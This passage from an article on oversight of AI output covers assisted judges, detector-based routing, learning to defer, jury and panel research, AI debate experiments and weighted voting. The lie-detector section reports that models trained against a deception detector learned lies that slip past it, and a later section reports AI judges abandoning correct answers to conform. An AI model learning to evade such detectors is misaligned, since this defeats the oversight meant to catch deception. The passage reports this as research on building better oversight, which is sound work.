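Practice seems to have mattered by the third round, when unaided individuals from the same pool of people were right 82.7% of the time across all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. Combining the AI judge with an unaided human majority now gave 90.3% accuracy, and adding the quotations made no real difference (90.5%). Showing the full output with its confidence lowered individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74% to 70%.

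Experienced judges had probably learned to find good evidence themselves, so they had less to gain from the AI judge's searches. The AI judge's verdicts on these sentences were still wrong as often as before, so following them did more harm. An overseer should therefore periodically repeat the comparison between assisted and unassisted judges, since help that works for new recruits may hold back the same people six months later.

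### Using a lie detector to decide what gets reviewed

An overseer can also choose a judge by looking for signs of deception inside the model that wrote the answer. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of this idea at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. The researchers fitted a simple classifier to a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, using responses already marked as truthful or deceptive. The classifier then scores new responses as RLHF training data is collected. Responses that look deceptive go to an expensive, trusted judge, and the rest go to a cheap judge who is easier to fool.

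The researchers simulated both kinds of judge with fixed probabilities instead of using people. A lie the detector missed would beat the truthful answer about 73% of the time, while a flagged lie would do so about 12% of the time. They set the detector to catch 99% of the lies in the training data. After training, 34% of the responses from the smallest Llama model (1 billion parameters) were deceptive and escaped detection, compared with 14% from the largest (405 billion).

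The trend is encouraging, but 14% undetected deception is high given that the detector missed only 1% of the training lies. One reason is that the trained model writes new responses, and training can reward whatever kind of lie the detector misses. The model's tendency to deceive before this stage of training mattered about as much.

False alarms are the main practical problem. When set to catch 90% of lies, the detector wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest Llama responses if its training examples came from the same source as the responses under review. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that detectors trained on other data wrongly flagged 4% to 14%. For Qwen, another family of models, the same change in training data raised the rate from 1.9% to at least 43%.

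Suppose 5% of 10,000 responses are deceptive. At a false alarm rate of 0.3%, the trusted judge would receive 450 deceptive responses and about 30 honest ones. At 43%, the judge would receive about 4,500 responses in total, including the same 450 deceptive ones, and most of the saving would be gone.

The researchers also tried rejecting every flagged response without consulting the trusted judge, and deception did not increase significantly. The trusted judge therefore added little in this setting, probably because the detector was rarely wrong. Rejection also did no measurable harm in one test with a false alarm rate of around 50%, but Hollinsworth and colleagues still recommend it only when false alarms are rare. The setting was also easier than real work, because every comparison paired one truthful response with one deceptive one, and anyone could have spotted the lie by reading the conversation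 carefully.

### Training a router to choose among experts

When several experts are available, the overseer has to decide which one to ask, as well as whether to use a cheap judge or a better one. Machine-learning researchers call this problem learning to defer. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (2024) describes a router that, for each item, either lets the model answer or picks one of the experts. Each wrong final answer counts as one mistake, whether the model or an expert gave it.

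The ideal router sends each item to whoever is most likely to be right about it, whether that is the model or an expert. Adding an expert could never make such a system worse, because the router would use the new expert only for items where that expert was the best choice. Yet Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) show in *When More Experts Hurt* that standard training methods can produce a worse system as the number of experts grows.

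Developers cannot train a router directly on its number of mistakes, because that number changes in jumps, so they use a smoother substitute. The usual substitutes treat asking each expert as an extra answer alongside the real ones, weighted by that expert's chance of being right, and then scale all the weights to total 100%. Suppose the correct answer to an item has a probability of 70% and the runner-up 20%. Adding one expert who is right 80% of the time shrinks these to 39% and 11%, and adding ten such experts shrinks them to 8% and 2%. The model then has to learn from a gap of about 6 points instead of 50, and its own answers get worse.

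Liu and colleagues tested this on photographs, using simulated experts who each knew a few breeds of dog. Going from 4 experts to 20 raised the system's error rate from 43% to 48% under one standard method and from 46% to 67% under another. Adding real human experts also raised the error rate on two other sets of images, in one case from 1.3% with 2 experts to 3.4% with 8.

They solve this by counting only one expert per training item, the one the router rates highest among those who got that item right. The total weight on experts then stays below 100% however many there are. With this change, the error rate in the dog experiment stayed between 41% and 43% regardless of the number of experts. The change also gave an error rate of 2.0% on the set of images where eight human experts had raised it to 3.4%.

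Even a well-trained router can overload a few judges. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) notes that a small group of experts is often favoured for most items, and in an oversight programme those people would become a bottleneck.

Training also needs a lot of data, because the standard set-up requires the right answer to every training item and each expert's verdict on it. With eight experts, 1,000 items require 8,000 verdicts. An overseer with only a few judges could do almost as well with a table of each judge's accuracy by topic. Both the training data and the table go out of date as judges' skills change. Jain and colleagues criticise work on learning to defer for treating people's skill as fixed, since the judges in their own study improved by more than seven points.

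### Specialists who can only rule things out

Sometimes no available expert can give the right answer. A cardiologist may be certain that a patient's symptoms do not come from the heart without knowing what causes them. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (ICLR 2026) presents a method for estimating an AI system's accuracy in such cases.

Each question has K possible answers, and each answer belongs to a different specialist's field. For every question, the overseer picks a specialist at random and asks whether the correct answer lies in their field. If the specialist says yes, the overseer knows the correct answer, and otherwise the overseer can rule out one wrong answer. Because the specialist was chosen at random, the answer ruled out is equally likely to be any of the K − 1 wrong ones.

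The calculation shown earlier for four options works for any number. If A is the system's accuracy and q is how often it picks the ruled-out answer, then q = (1 − A) / (K − 1), which rearranges to:

A = 1 − (K − 1)q

If there are four options and the system picks the ruled-out answer 10% of the time, its accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.10, or 70%.

This estimate is less precise than one from known answers, because multiplying q by K − 1 also multiplies the sampling error. With 400 exclusions, the 70% estimate has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, compared with 4.5 for 400 questions with known answers. To match that precision, the overseer needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many exclusions as known answers. That is just under four times as many here, but 71 times for a system that is right 20% of the time on questions with 16 options.

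The experiments show the same pattern. On medical exam questions, estimates from 300 exclusions per run averaged 92.7%, the same as the accuracy measured with the full answer key. On a harder set with ten options, the estimates averaged 77% and the true accuracy was 78%, but individual runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 12 points. On a small set of Japanese financial reports covering 16 industries, exclusions gave an estimate of 11%, while known answers gave 19%. Combining a few known answers with many exclusions, each weighted by its precision, was usually more reliable than using either alone.

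The researchers also used exclusions to guide an automatic search for better ways to organise AI models into a team. The resulting systems did better than hand-designed ones on science, mathematics and medical questions, although the paper reports only the better-performing of two versions of the signal.

However, the researchers generated the exclusions from existing answer keys, not by asking specialists. The experiments therefore confirm the statistics but don't show how reliably real experts can rule out answers. If a specialist rejected the correct answer one time in ten when asked about it, and those errors were unrelated to the system's, the estimate for the 70% system would fall to about 64%.

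Choosing the exclusions at random matters even more. If specialists can choose what to rule out, they will probably pick the most obviously wrong answer, which the system also rarely picks. Suppose the system is wrong 30% of the time but chooses the ruled-out answer in only one in ten of those cases instead of one in three. Then q is 3%, and the formula gives an accuracy of 91%, although the system is right only 70% of the time. If specialists instead rule out the most tempting wrong answer, and the system chooses it in six in ten of those cases, the formula gives 46%. The overseer must therefore choose which option each specialist considers.

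### Splitting one question among specialists

Many questions need several kinds of expertise at once. The overseer can divide them into parts, but the parts may be as hard to judge as the whole, and the overseer also has to decide how to combine the verdicts.

Suppose a panel of three has to approve a chatbot's advice about a painkiller only if the drug is safe for the patient and the dose is right:

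| | Is the drug safe? | Is the dose right? | Approve the advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The panel is inconsistent even though each of the three judges is consistent. A majority accepts the drug and a majority accepts the dose, which together mean that the advice should pass, yet a majority votes to reject it. This is the doctrinal paradox, which *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) traces to 1986 work by Kornhauser and Sager on court cases. In a typical example, judges must decide whether there was a valid contract and whether the defendant broke it, and the defendant is liable only if both are true. According to *A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010), Kornhauser and Sager admitted that they had "no clear understanding"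 of what a court should do.

When approval requires every part to pass, voting on the parts is always at least as lenient as voting on the whole. *A general method* points out that votes on the parts will approve anything that a vote on the whole approves. They can also approve something that a vote on the whole would reject.

*The doctrinal paradox* (2018) compares the procedures on the assumption that each part has a true answer. Suppose three judges are each right 75% of the time on each part, with independent errors. Voting on the parts then approves 71% of sound advice, while voting on the whole approves only 59%. But voting on the parts also approves 13% of advice with one flawed part, compared with 9% for voting on the whole. If a bad approval could put someone in hospital, the overseer may prefer to vote on the whole, even though it rejects more sound advice.

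In this example, the two procedures give different results on 12% of sound advice and 4% of advice with one flaw. It is less clear how often this happens in real panels, and *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) says it is uncertain whether the paradox is a significant concern in practice. An overseer should still choose the procedure before seeing any votes, since anyone who chooses afterwards could pick whichever one gives the result they want.

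When each part goes to a different specialist, nobody votes on the whole, so the verdicts on the parts decide the outcome. This often works well. Two specialists who are each right 95% of the time on their own part would approve 90% of sound advice and only 5% of advice with one flaw. However, the advantage shrinks as the number of parts grows. Ten such specialists, each judging one of ten parts, would together approve only 60% of sound advice.

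Specialists who each check one part of an answer can also miss mistakes that come from how the parts combine. A specialist checking the drug might pass paracetamol for a patient on warfarin, and another checking the dose might pass the usual daily maximum. But taking that much every day can strengthen warfarin's effect and raise the risk of bleeding. Both specialists answered their own question correctly, so the overseer also needs someone to read the complete answer, at least for a random sample of items.

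## Voting separately or discussing first

When several judges assess the same answer, the overseer can either count their separate verdicts or let them talk first. Suppose five judges read the advice to take ibuprofen for a sore knee, and only one, a nurse, knows that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin. If they vote separately, they approve the advice four to one. In a discussion, the nurse could show the others the warning on the leaflet and change the verdict. But after hearing four colleagues praise the answer, the nurse might also keep quiet, or raise the point and then give in.

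### Juries and trial judges

Juries are the most studied groups that discuss before deciding. For *The American Jury* (1966), the lawyer Harry Kalven and the social scientist Hans Zeisel asked 555 American trial judges to report the jury's verdict in 3,576 trials from the 1950s and the verdict they would have reached themselves. Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues partly repeated the study in *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (2005), using 318 trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, DC.

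| | Kalven and Zeisel, 1950s | Eisenberg and colleagues, 2000–2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Both convict | 64% | 62% |
| Both acquit | 14% | 13% |
| Only the trial judge would convict | 19% | 19% |
| Only the jury convicts | 3% | 6% |

Trial judges and juries agreed in 78% of the earlier trials and 75% of the later ones. Both figures count each hung jury, one that cannot agree on a verdict, as half a conviction and half an acquittal. According to *The Hung Jury* (Hans, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues), Kalven and Zeisel took that split from one experienced prosecutor's estimate. If every hung jury counts as a disagreement, agreement falls to about 75% and 70%. Trial judges and juries both convict most defendants, so they would agree about 61% of the time by chance. Correcting the original 78% and 75% for chance gives a kappa of 0.43 for the earlier trials and 0.36 for the later ones.

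These figures can't show how often juries are right, because the true verdict is seldom known. When a trial judge and a jury disagree, one of them must be wrong, so with 78% agreement their average accuracy is at most 89%. If they were equally accurate and made independent errors, each would be right about 87% of the time. But their errors may not have been independent, because they watched the same witnesses and a convincing liar could have fooled both. The trial judges' verdicts were also hypothetical, while the juries' had real consequences.

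Eisenberg and colleagues asked trial judges and jurors to rate the strength of the prosecution's evidence from 1 to 7. Among trials that the judge rated in the middle of the scale, only the judge would have convicted in 35, and only the jury convicted in 10. The complexity of the evidence explained little of the disagreement. Eisenberg and colleagues conclude that juries require stronger evidence to convict. Trial judges and juries seem to differ mainly in their standards, like the two pharmacists who disagree about what a chatbot should tell patients.

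### Does the first majority always win?

Kalven and Zeisel also interviewed jurors from 225 trials to reconstruct how each jury had voted on its first ballot. *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001), a review of 206 studies, reports that the side with the initial majority won more than 90% of the time. If the same held for panels of judges, the nurse would usually lose.

Kalven and Zeisel's data don't establish their conclusion that deliberation matters little. Jurors may discuss a case at length before the first ballot, and the initial majority would already reflect any persuasion at that stage. And in easy cases, the majority would prevail even if nobody influenced anyone.

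A later study of felony trials found that juries departed from their initial majority more often. *Hung Juries*, an account by one of the study's researchers, reports that when a large majority first favoured conviction, the jury acquitted more than 12% of the time. Of the 71 juries that began with a large majority for acquittal, only 3 (about 4%) convicted. Hans and colleagues cite an experiment in which mock juries were also more willing to give way to a minority that favoured acquittal than to one that favoured conviction.

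This asymmetry probably reflects the rule that jurors must acquit if they have a reasonable doubt, which gives an advantage to someone who raises a doubt. An overseer could give the nurse a similar advantage by telling judges to reject an answer whenever a specific safety concern remains unresolved, but the judges would then also reject more sound answers.

Jurors in the minority also seem to need initial support from others to hold out. Kalven and Zeisel found that most hung juries had been substantially divided on the first ballot, even when only one or two jurors held out to the end. Hans and colleagues caution that this finding rests on very small numbers.

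### Jury size and the number of votes required

A larger jury is more likely to include at least two people who share a minority view. If one person in ten would notice a particular flaw, a random jury of six has a 47% chance of including at least one such person and an 11% chance of including two or more. For a jury of twelve, the chances are 72% and 34%.

Saks and Marti (1997), in *Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Jury Size*, combined 17 studies that compared the two sizes, covering 2,061 juries and about 15,000 jurors. Twelve-person juries took longer, hung more often and appeared more likely to include members of minority groups. They may also have remembered testimony more accurately. A mix of views could help memory too. Devine and colleagues describe an experiment in which mock juries with mixed views on the death penalty recalled the evidence better than juries made up only of those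 willing to impose it.

The number of votes required affects how people discuss a case. For *Inside the Jury* (1983), Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington showed a filmed murder trial to 69 mock juries of twelve. Some juries needed a unanimous verdict, while others needed only ten or eight votes. The unanimous juries deliberated almost twice as long as those that needed eight votes, and examined the evidence more thoroughly. Under majority rule, jurors in small minorities contributed less, since the others could reach a verdict without them.

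More thorough discussion does not guarantee a more accurate verdict. Two-thirds of the studies that Devine and colleagues review used mock juries, which typically had 30 minutes to deliberate. Researchers can control these experiments much better than real trials, but mock jurors may give in more easily because their verdicts have no real consequences.

### When unanimity encourages people to hide their doubts

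In *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), the political scientist Timothy Feddersen and the economist Wolfgang Pesendorfer argue that requiring unanimity to convict, which seems to protect innocent defendants, can put them at greater risk of conviction if jurors think strategically. A juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. A juror who privately doubts the defendant's guilt might therefore reason that, whenever their vote matters, everyone else has seen evidence of guilt, which makes voting to convict seem sensible.

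Suppose guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, each juror's private evidence points the right way 70% of the time, and jurors want to convict if guilt is more likely than not. Let x be the probability that a juror with evidence of innocence votes to convict anyway. Each juror then votes to convict an innocent defendant with probability 0.3 + 0.7x, and a guilty one with probability 0.7 + 0.3x. In a jury of n people, a juror with evidence of innocence has no reason to prefer either vote when:

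0.7 × (0.3 + 0.7x)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.3 × (0.7 + 0.3x)ⁿ⁻¹

The left side is the probability that the defendant is innocent, this juror's evidence points to innocence and everyone else votes to convict. The right side is the same probability for a guilty defendant. (Both leave out the starting probability of one half, which cancels.)

With three jurors, a juror whose own evidence suggests innocence votes to convict 31% of the time, and with six, 65% of the time. The jury then convicts an innocent defendant 14% of the time with three jurors and 19% with six. If jurors simply voted according to their own evidence, it would do so 3% of the time with three and less than 0.1% with six. With two jurors, neither has a reason to vote against their own evidence, because the other's vote to convict would only offset it. Under these assumptions, a rule like the EU's two-person check would therefore not encourage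 judges to vote against their own evidence, but a rule that five judges must all approve an answer could.

Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey tested the theory in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), using jars of coloured balls instead of trials. Each participant privately drew one ball and then voted on which jar the group had. Under unanimity, more than a third of the participants whose ball pointed to "innocence" voted to convict in groups of three, and almost half did in groups of six. This is strong evidence that people vote strategically. But groups of six made fewer false convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of what the theory predicted.

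The theory also assumes that jurors cannot talk. In the same experiments, most participants reported their evidence honestly in a straw poll before the real vote. Peter Coughlan argues in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (2000) that unanimity can work well if jurors communicate and want similar outcomes.

Davenport and Winet (2022) argue in *Pivotal voting* that the chance to tip a group's decision also skews the results of juries and other votes. Their example is a juror who has yet to vote when nine others want to convict and ten votes are needed. An overseer can avoid both problems by collecting votes at the same time, hiding the running total and scoring judges on their own accuracy instead of the panel's.

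### Facts that only one person knows

The nurse's knowledge about warfarin helps the panel only if it comes up. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president. One candidate was the best on the full set of facts. When every member had all the facts, 83% of the groups chose that candidate. When the researchers divided the facts so that each member saw only some of the best candidate's strengths, fewer than a quarter of the groups chose that candidate, even though the members still had all the facts between them.

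One reason is that a fact is more likely to come up when more members know it. If each member of a group of four has an independent 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact all four know has a 76% chance of coming up (1 − 0.7⁴), compared with 30% for a fact only one member knows. People also start with preferences based on the facts they all know, which gives them less reason to look for new facts.

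Later experiments confirmed the problem. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012), by Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod, combined 65 studies with 3,189 groups. Groups whose members held different pieces of the evidence were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups in which everyone had all of it. Groups made better decisions when they mentioned more of the facts that only one member knew. They decided equally well in person and by computer, so an overseer need not bring judges into one room.

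The researchers designed these tasks so that the shared facts pointed to the wrong answer. That may be uncommon in ordinary work, but it happens with the ibuprofen advice, where all five judges can see that the answer is friendly and clear and only one knows why it is dangerous.

### Confidence and unequal partners

People can help each other by saying how sure they are, even without exchanging facts. In *Optimally Interacting Minds* (2010), Bahador Bahrami and colleagues showed pairs of people two brief displays and asked which contained a slightly more visible patch. Each person answered privately, and pairs that disagreed then discussed their answers and decided together. Pairs of similar ability did better than their better member, but only when they could talk. When one partner was much weaker, the pair did worse than the better member alone.

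Bahrami and colleagues explain this with a model in which partners share their confidence accurately but don't adjust for which of them is usually right. If s₁ and s₂ are the two people's sensitivities, a measure of how well they detect small differences, the pair's sensitivity is:

(s₁ + s₂) / √2

Under this formula, the pair's sensitivity is higher than the better partner's only if the weaker partner's sensitivity is more than about 41% of the better one's (√2 − 1). Suppose the formula also applied to drug advice, with normally distributed errors. A pharmacist who is right 90% of the time and a colleague who is right 75% of the time would together be right 92% of the time. If the colleague were right only 60% of the time, the pair would be right 86% of the time. The colleague would need to be right about 70% of the time for the pair to match the pharmacist alone.

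People seem to find it hard to give a better partner more influence. In *Equality Bias Impairs Collective Decision-Making Across Cultures* (2015), Ali Mahmoodi and colleagues used a similar task in Denmark, Iran and China. Partners gave each other's opinions nearly equal weight even when one was clearly more accurate. Neither telling them about the gap nor offering money for accurate joint decisions removed this bias. An overseer who knows that one judge is much better should therefore not rely on discussion to give that judge the right amount of influence.

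A visual task cannot show what happens when one partner explains something, because describing a faint patch doesn't help the weaker partner see it. A pharmacist who finds the relevant leaflet, however, can give it to anyone to read. Discussion is therefore more promising when the better judge can point to evidence than when that judge can only report an impression.

### Many small discussions

Discussion can make people copy each other, which reduces the benefit of combining their answers. One solution is to split people into several small groups and keep the groups' discussions separate. Joaquín Navajas and colleagues tried this with a live crowd of 5,180 people in *Aggregated Knowledge from a Small Number of Debates Outperforms the Wisdom of Large Crowds* (2018). People first worked alone to estimate quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then discussed some of the questions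 in groups of five and agreed on an answer. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of all the individual estimates.

In discussion, people can explain how they reached their estimates, and the others can reject an absurd one before it affects the average. An overseer with 20 people could hold these discussions in four groups of five instead of one large meeting. A persuasive mistake would then affect only one group, unless the groups shared the same gap in knowledge.

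The results may not carry over to verdicts with two options. A group can compromise between two estimates of a tower's height, and the compromise may be closer to the truth than either estimate, but there is no compromise between "safe" and "dangerous". AISI cites this experiment when it asks whether raters should discuss AI outputs before rating them, but a tower's height is a much simpler question than most that an overseer would want to discuss.

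### Voting and discussion after an AI debate

Carro and colleagues come closest to answering AISI's question. In their experiments, published in October 2026, 507 people recruited online judged pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological subjects, such as nuclear fusion and black holes. The participants were not experts in these subjects and were not allowed to look anything up. Each gave an answer and a confidence score, read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then answered again.

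Some participants then joined a chat room with other people for 3 to 10 minutes, where a coordinator encouraged everyone to contribute. Others exchanged arguments with two AI judges, each defending one of the statements. Afterwards, participants in both conditions gave a third answer individually. The comparison group questioned a single AI consultant instead of reading a debate.

| Procedure | At the start | After debate or consultancy | After discussion |
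|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy, one judge | 51.3% | 48.8% | |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI judges | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Debate, majority of three judges | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
| Debate, confidence-weighted vote of the same three | 45.8% | 65.3% | |

The improvements after debate were statistically significant for single judges and for both kinds of vote. Discussion among people brought no improvement, as six of the 127 people changed from a wrong answer to the right one during the discussion and seven did the opposite. The small improvement after discussion with AI judges was not significant.

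Voting had the highest scores, but this is weak evidence that it works better than discussion. The researchers formed the voting panels afterward, by sorting 216 individual answers from the other experiments into 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate. The majority was right in 45 groups (62.5%), and the true rate could plausibly be from about 51% to 73%. Weighting votes by confidence gave the right answer in only two more groups. The scores are also measured differently, because the discussion figures count each person's answer while the voting figures count one verdict per group.

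Majority voting also exaggerates the improvement. Individual accuracy in these groups rose by 13 points after the debate, since 20% of people corrected a wrong answer and 7% abandoned a right one, while the majority's accuracy rose by 19 points. Condorcet's theorem implies that a majority amplifies its members' tendency to be right or wrong, so a debate that moves people from just below 50% accuracy to well above it will look more effective when researchers measure the majority's accuracy.

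The panel members' beliefs mattered much more than the voting method. When most members of a group had started with a correct general belief about the subject, the majority was right 83% of the time after the debate. When most had started with a false one, debate raised the group's accuracy from 19% to 42%, which was still below chance.

Discussion may have failed to help because the participants had all read the same debate and could not consult other sources, so nobody knew a decisive fact that the others did not. The discussions were also short, and Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves without having experts check them. Discussion might help more among specialists from different fields who have time to find evidence.

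The discussions raised average confidence from 66 to 71 out of 100 but did not change accuracy. Before discussion, more confident answers had been more likely to be right. In a pooled analysis, 61% of all answers given straight after a debate were right, compared with 74% of those with a confidence of at least 75. An overseer who wants to use confidence to decide which verdicts to trust should therefore collect it before the judges talk to each other.

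### AI panels under pressure to agree

Carro and colleagues also tested panels of AI judges, which they instructed to start with either a true or a false belief about the subject. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, the panels' accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Most of the drop came from panels in which the majority had started with the true belief. But panels failed to agree 4.1% of the time, and counting these failures as wrong answers, as the researchers did, could account for much of the drop.

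The transcripts of individual votes give better evidence of conformity. When consensus was required, 54% of the AI judges in the minority changed their answer, compared with 5% of those in the majority. Without that requirement, the figures were 25% and 8%. In panels of identical models, judges in the minority also appeared to give up a correct answer more often than a wrong one.

Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3% when the judges used different models and had different assigned personalities. In panels made up of copies of one model, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. We can't tell from this experiment whether the different models or the different personalities made the difference. Carro and colleagues also did not test voting with diverse panels, so voting might have worked just as well.

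Applying these results directly to people would be risky, because an AI judge told to believe something false may not respond to arguments as a mistaken person would. The researchers also never required a group of people to reach a consensus.

### Doctors who discuss their disagreements

Medical specialists have long settled difficult cases by discussion, and in some fields they record their separate opinions first. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards for evaluating machine learning* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) compared separate grading with discussion for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Three retina specialists separately graded 1,813 usable photographs, then discussed every photograph they had disagreed on until they reached a consensus. Three ophthalmologists without specialist training in the retina also graded the photographs.

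The final consensus identified 210 images with moderate or worse disease. These are the proportions that each group had found before any discussion:

| | Individual graders | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Retina specialists | 74–82% | 88% |
| Ophthalmologists | 75–76% | 84% |

Voting found most of the cases without any discussion. If the ophthalmologists' misses had been independent, their majority would have found about 85% of the cases, close to the share it actually found. So they seem to have mostly missed different cases, unlike the A/B testing practitioners, who shared the same beliefs about web pages. The specialists' majority still missed 25 of the 210 cases, which they found only through discussion.

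However, this comparison can't show that discussion is more accurate than voting. The answer key came from the specialists' own discussion, so the vote could at best have matched it. If one persuasive specialist had talked the other two into a mistake, the study would have counted that mistake as correct. Settling the question would require an independent test, such as following patients to see whose eyesight deteriorated.

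The reasons for the disagreements make it plausible that the discussion usually helped. A specialist reviewed 193 images on which the ophthalmologists' majority differed from the consensus. In 36% of them, the graders had missed a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. Another 20% involved marks that could be mistaken for disease, such as those left by dust on the lens. In a discussion, one doctor can point to a spot on the photograph and the others can look again, as the nurse can point to the leaflet.

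Discussion also revealed differences in standards. Some specialists had been using a wider area of the eye than others when deciding whether a patient needed referral for swelling of the retina. In a vote, this would have appeared as separate disagreements about individual patients. Once the specialists noticed the cause, they agreed on one definition and reassessed the affected images.

Reaching consensus took a lot of time, so Krause and colleagues used it for only a small part of their data. They trained an AI system on more than 1.6 million images with ordinary grades and used 3,737 images with consensus grades to adjust it. An overseer could likewise reserve long discussions for test items and use separate votes for everyday work. Test items deserve the extra attention because an error in an answer key affects the score of every judge who takes the test.

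This also works when doctors confer online. *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* compared online panels with the usual in-person procedure and found very high agreement, with weighted kappas from 0.92 to 0.96 (weighted kappa penalizes large differences in grade more than small ones). Panels that used a checklist of visible features settled cases in fewer rounds.

### A procedure that uses both

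An overseer can ask judges to answer privately, discuss selected items and then answer privately again. Carro and colleagues did this in chat rooms, but without selecting items, and the discussion did not help. The case for adding discussion therefore depends on choosing items that some judge has something useful to say about.

Each judge records a verdict, a confidence score and the main evidence for the verdict before seeing anyone else's opinion. This step has the best support. The doctors' separate grades produced a useful majority vote before any discussion, and the confidence scores in Carro and colleagues' study were informative when people gave them before talking. Private answers also let the overseer measure each judge's competence, which is impossible if the only record is a joint verdict.

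The overseer then selects items for discussion, and the obvious choice is those on which the judges disagree, as in the retinopathy study. If three judges are each right 90% of the time and make independent errors, they will disagree on 27% of items. At five minutes per discussion, discussing only those items would take an average of 1.35 minutes across all items, instead of five. The overseer should add a random sample of unanimous verdicts to catch shared mistakes. The judges should also discuss any item on which one of them has cited a specific fact, even if the vote was four to one. The experiments on unshared information indirectly support this, since they show how easily a group can overlook such a fact.

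The discussion should begin with evidence that only one judge has listed. The coordinator can read it out without saying who wrote it or how the vote went, so the nurse's point about warfarin comes up even if the nurse is reluctant to speak. This follows from the research on groups, but none of the experiments described here tested it with judges of AI output. The judges should not have to agree at the end. This part of the procedure is less certain, because the evidence against forced consensus comes mainly from AI panels, and Navajas and colleagues' groups did well when they had to settle on one estimate.

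Finally, the judges vote again in private, and the overseer keeps both sets of votes. Privacy makes it easier to disagree with the group, and no judge can see whether their own vote will decide the result. A unanimous second vote is weaker evidence than a unanimous first one, because the judges have heard the same arguments. If four judges change their minds after reading the leaflet, the panel has good reason to reject the advice because of the leaflet, not because of the number of votes.

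To find out whether discussion is worth the time, the overseer can include some test items and count how many answers change from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. Carro and colleagues found six changes for the better and seven for the worse, which is about what chance would produce. With 13 changes, at least 11 would have to be improvements before the overseer could be reasonably confident that the discussion was helping. Even that threshold assumes the changes are independent, although people in the same discussion influence one another.

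## Weighting votes when competence is known

A majority vote gives the best and worst judges on a panel the same influence. An overseer who has measured each judge's competence can do better by giving better judges' votes more weight. For a question with two possible answers, Bayes' rule determines the best weights.

### Deriving the weights

Suppose a pharmacist who is right 90% of the time calls a chatbot's answer dangerous, and three non-experts who are each right 60% of the time call it safe. Assume that their errors are independent and that, before anyone votes, the answer is as likely to be dangerous as safe. If the answer is dangerous, the probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.4³, or 0.0576. If the answer is safe, it is 0.1 × 0.6³, or 0.0216. The odds that the answer is dangerous are therefore about 2.7 to 1, a probability of 73%.

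Each judge multiplies the odds of the answer they chose by p / (1 − p), where p is their competence. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each vote should count:

ln(p / (1 − p))

The pharmacist's vote has a weight of 2.20, and each non-expert's has a weight of 0.41. The three non-experts' votes total 1.22, so the pharmacist's answer wins. It would take six non-experts to outvote the pharmacist. A judge who is right half the time has a weight of zero, and one who is right less often has a negative weight, because their vote is evidence for the opposite answer.

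The pharmacist's vote always decides this panel's verdict, so the panel is right 90% of the time, the same as the pharmacist alone. But the other votes help the overseer judge how far to trust each verdict. The verdict is right 97% of the time when all four agree and 73% of the time when all three non-experts disagree with the pharmacist. The overseer could send the items with that disagreement, about 8% of the total, to a second expert.

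Nitzan and Paroush (1982) showed in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* that no rule is right more often than the weighted vote under these assumptions. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, give an example in which weaker judges improve the result. Two judges are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. A simple majority of all five is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than either strong judge alone, but the weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time. It follows the two strong judges when they agree and the majority of the other three when they don't. Many other sets of weights would produce the same verdicts, so rough weights are often good enough.

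The rule can go badly wrong when judges share errors. Suppose three pharmacists, each right 80% of the time, learned from the same textbook and always give the same answer. A nurse who is right 90% of the time disagrees with them. The pharmacists' weights add up to 4.16 against the nurse's 2.20, so the rule would give the pharmacists an 88% chance of being right. But their three votes provide only as much evidence as one, so the nurse actually has a 69% chance of being right. Shapley and Grofman suggest grouping judges whose errors are correlated, finding the best rule within each group, and then weighting each group's verdict as if it came from a single judge.

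### Uneven errors

A single weight per judge assumes that the judge misses faults as often as they raise false alarms. The two judges of drug advice whose confusion matrices appeared earlier were both 80% accurate, but judge A caught only one of ten dangerous answers and judge B caught nine. A vote of "dangerous" should count the logarithm of the judge's detection rate divided by their false alarm rate. A vote of "safe" should count the logarithm of their miss rate divided by the rate at which they correctly pass safe answers. Positive numbers are evidence of danger:

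| | Vote of "dangerous" | Vote of "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | +1.39 | −0.08 |
| Judge B | +1.39 | −2.05 |

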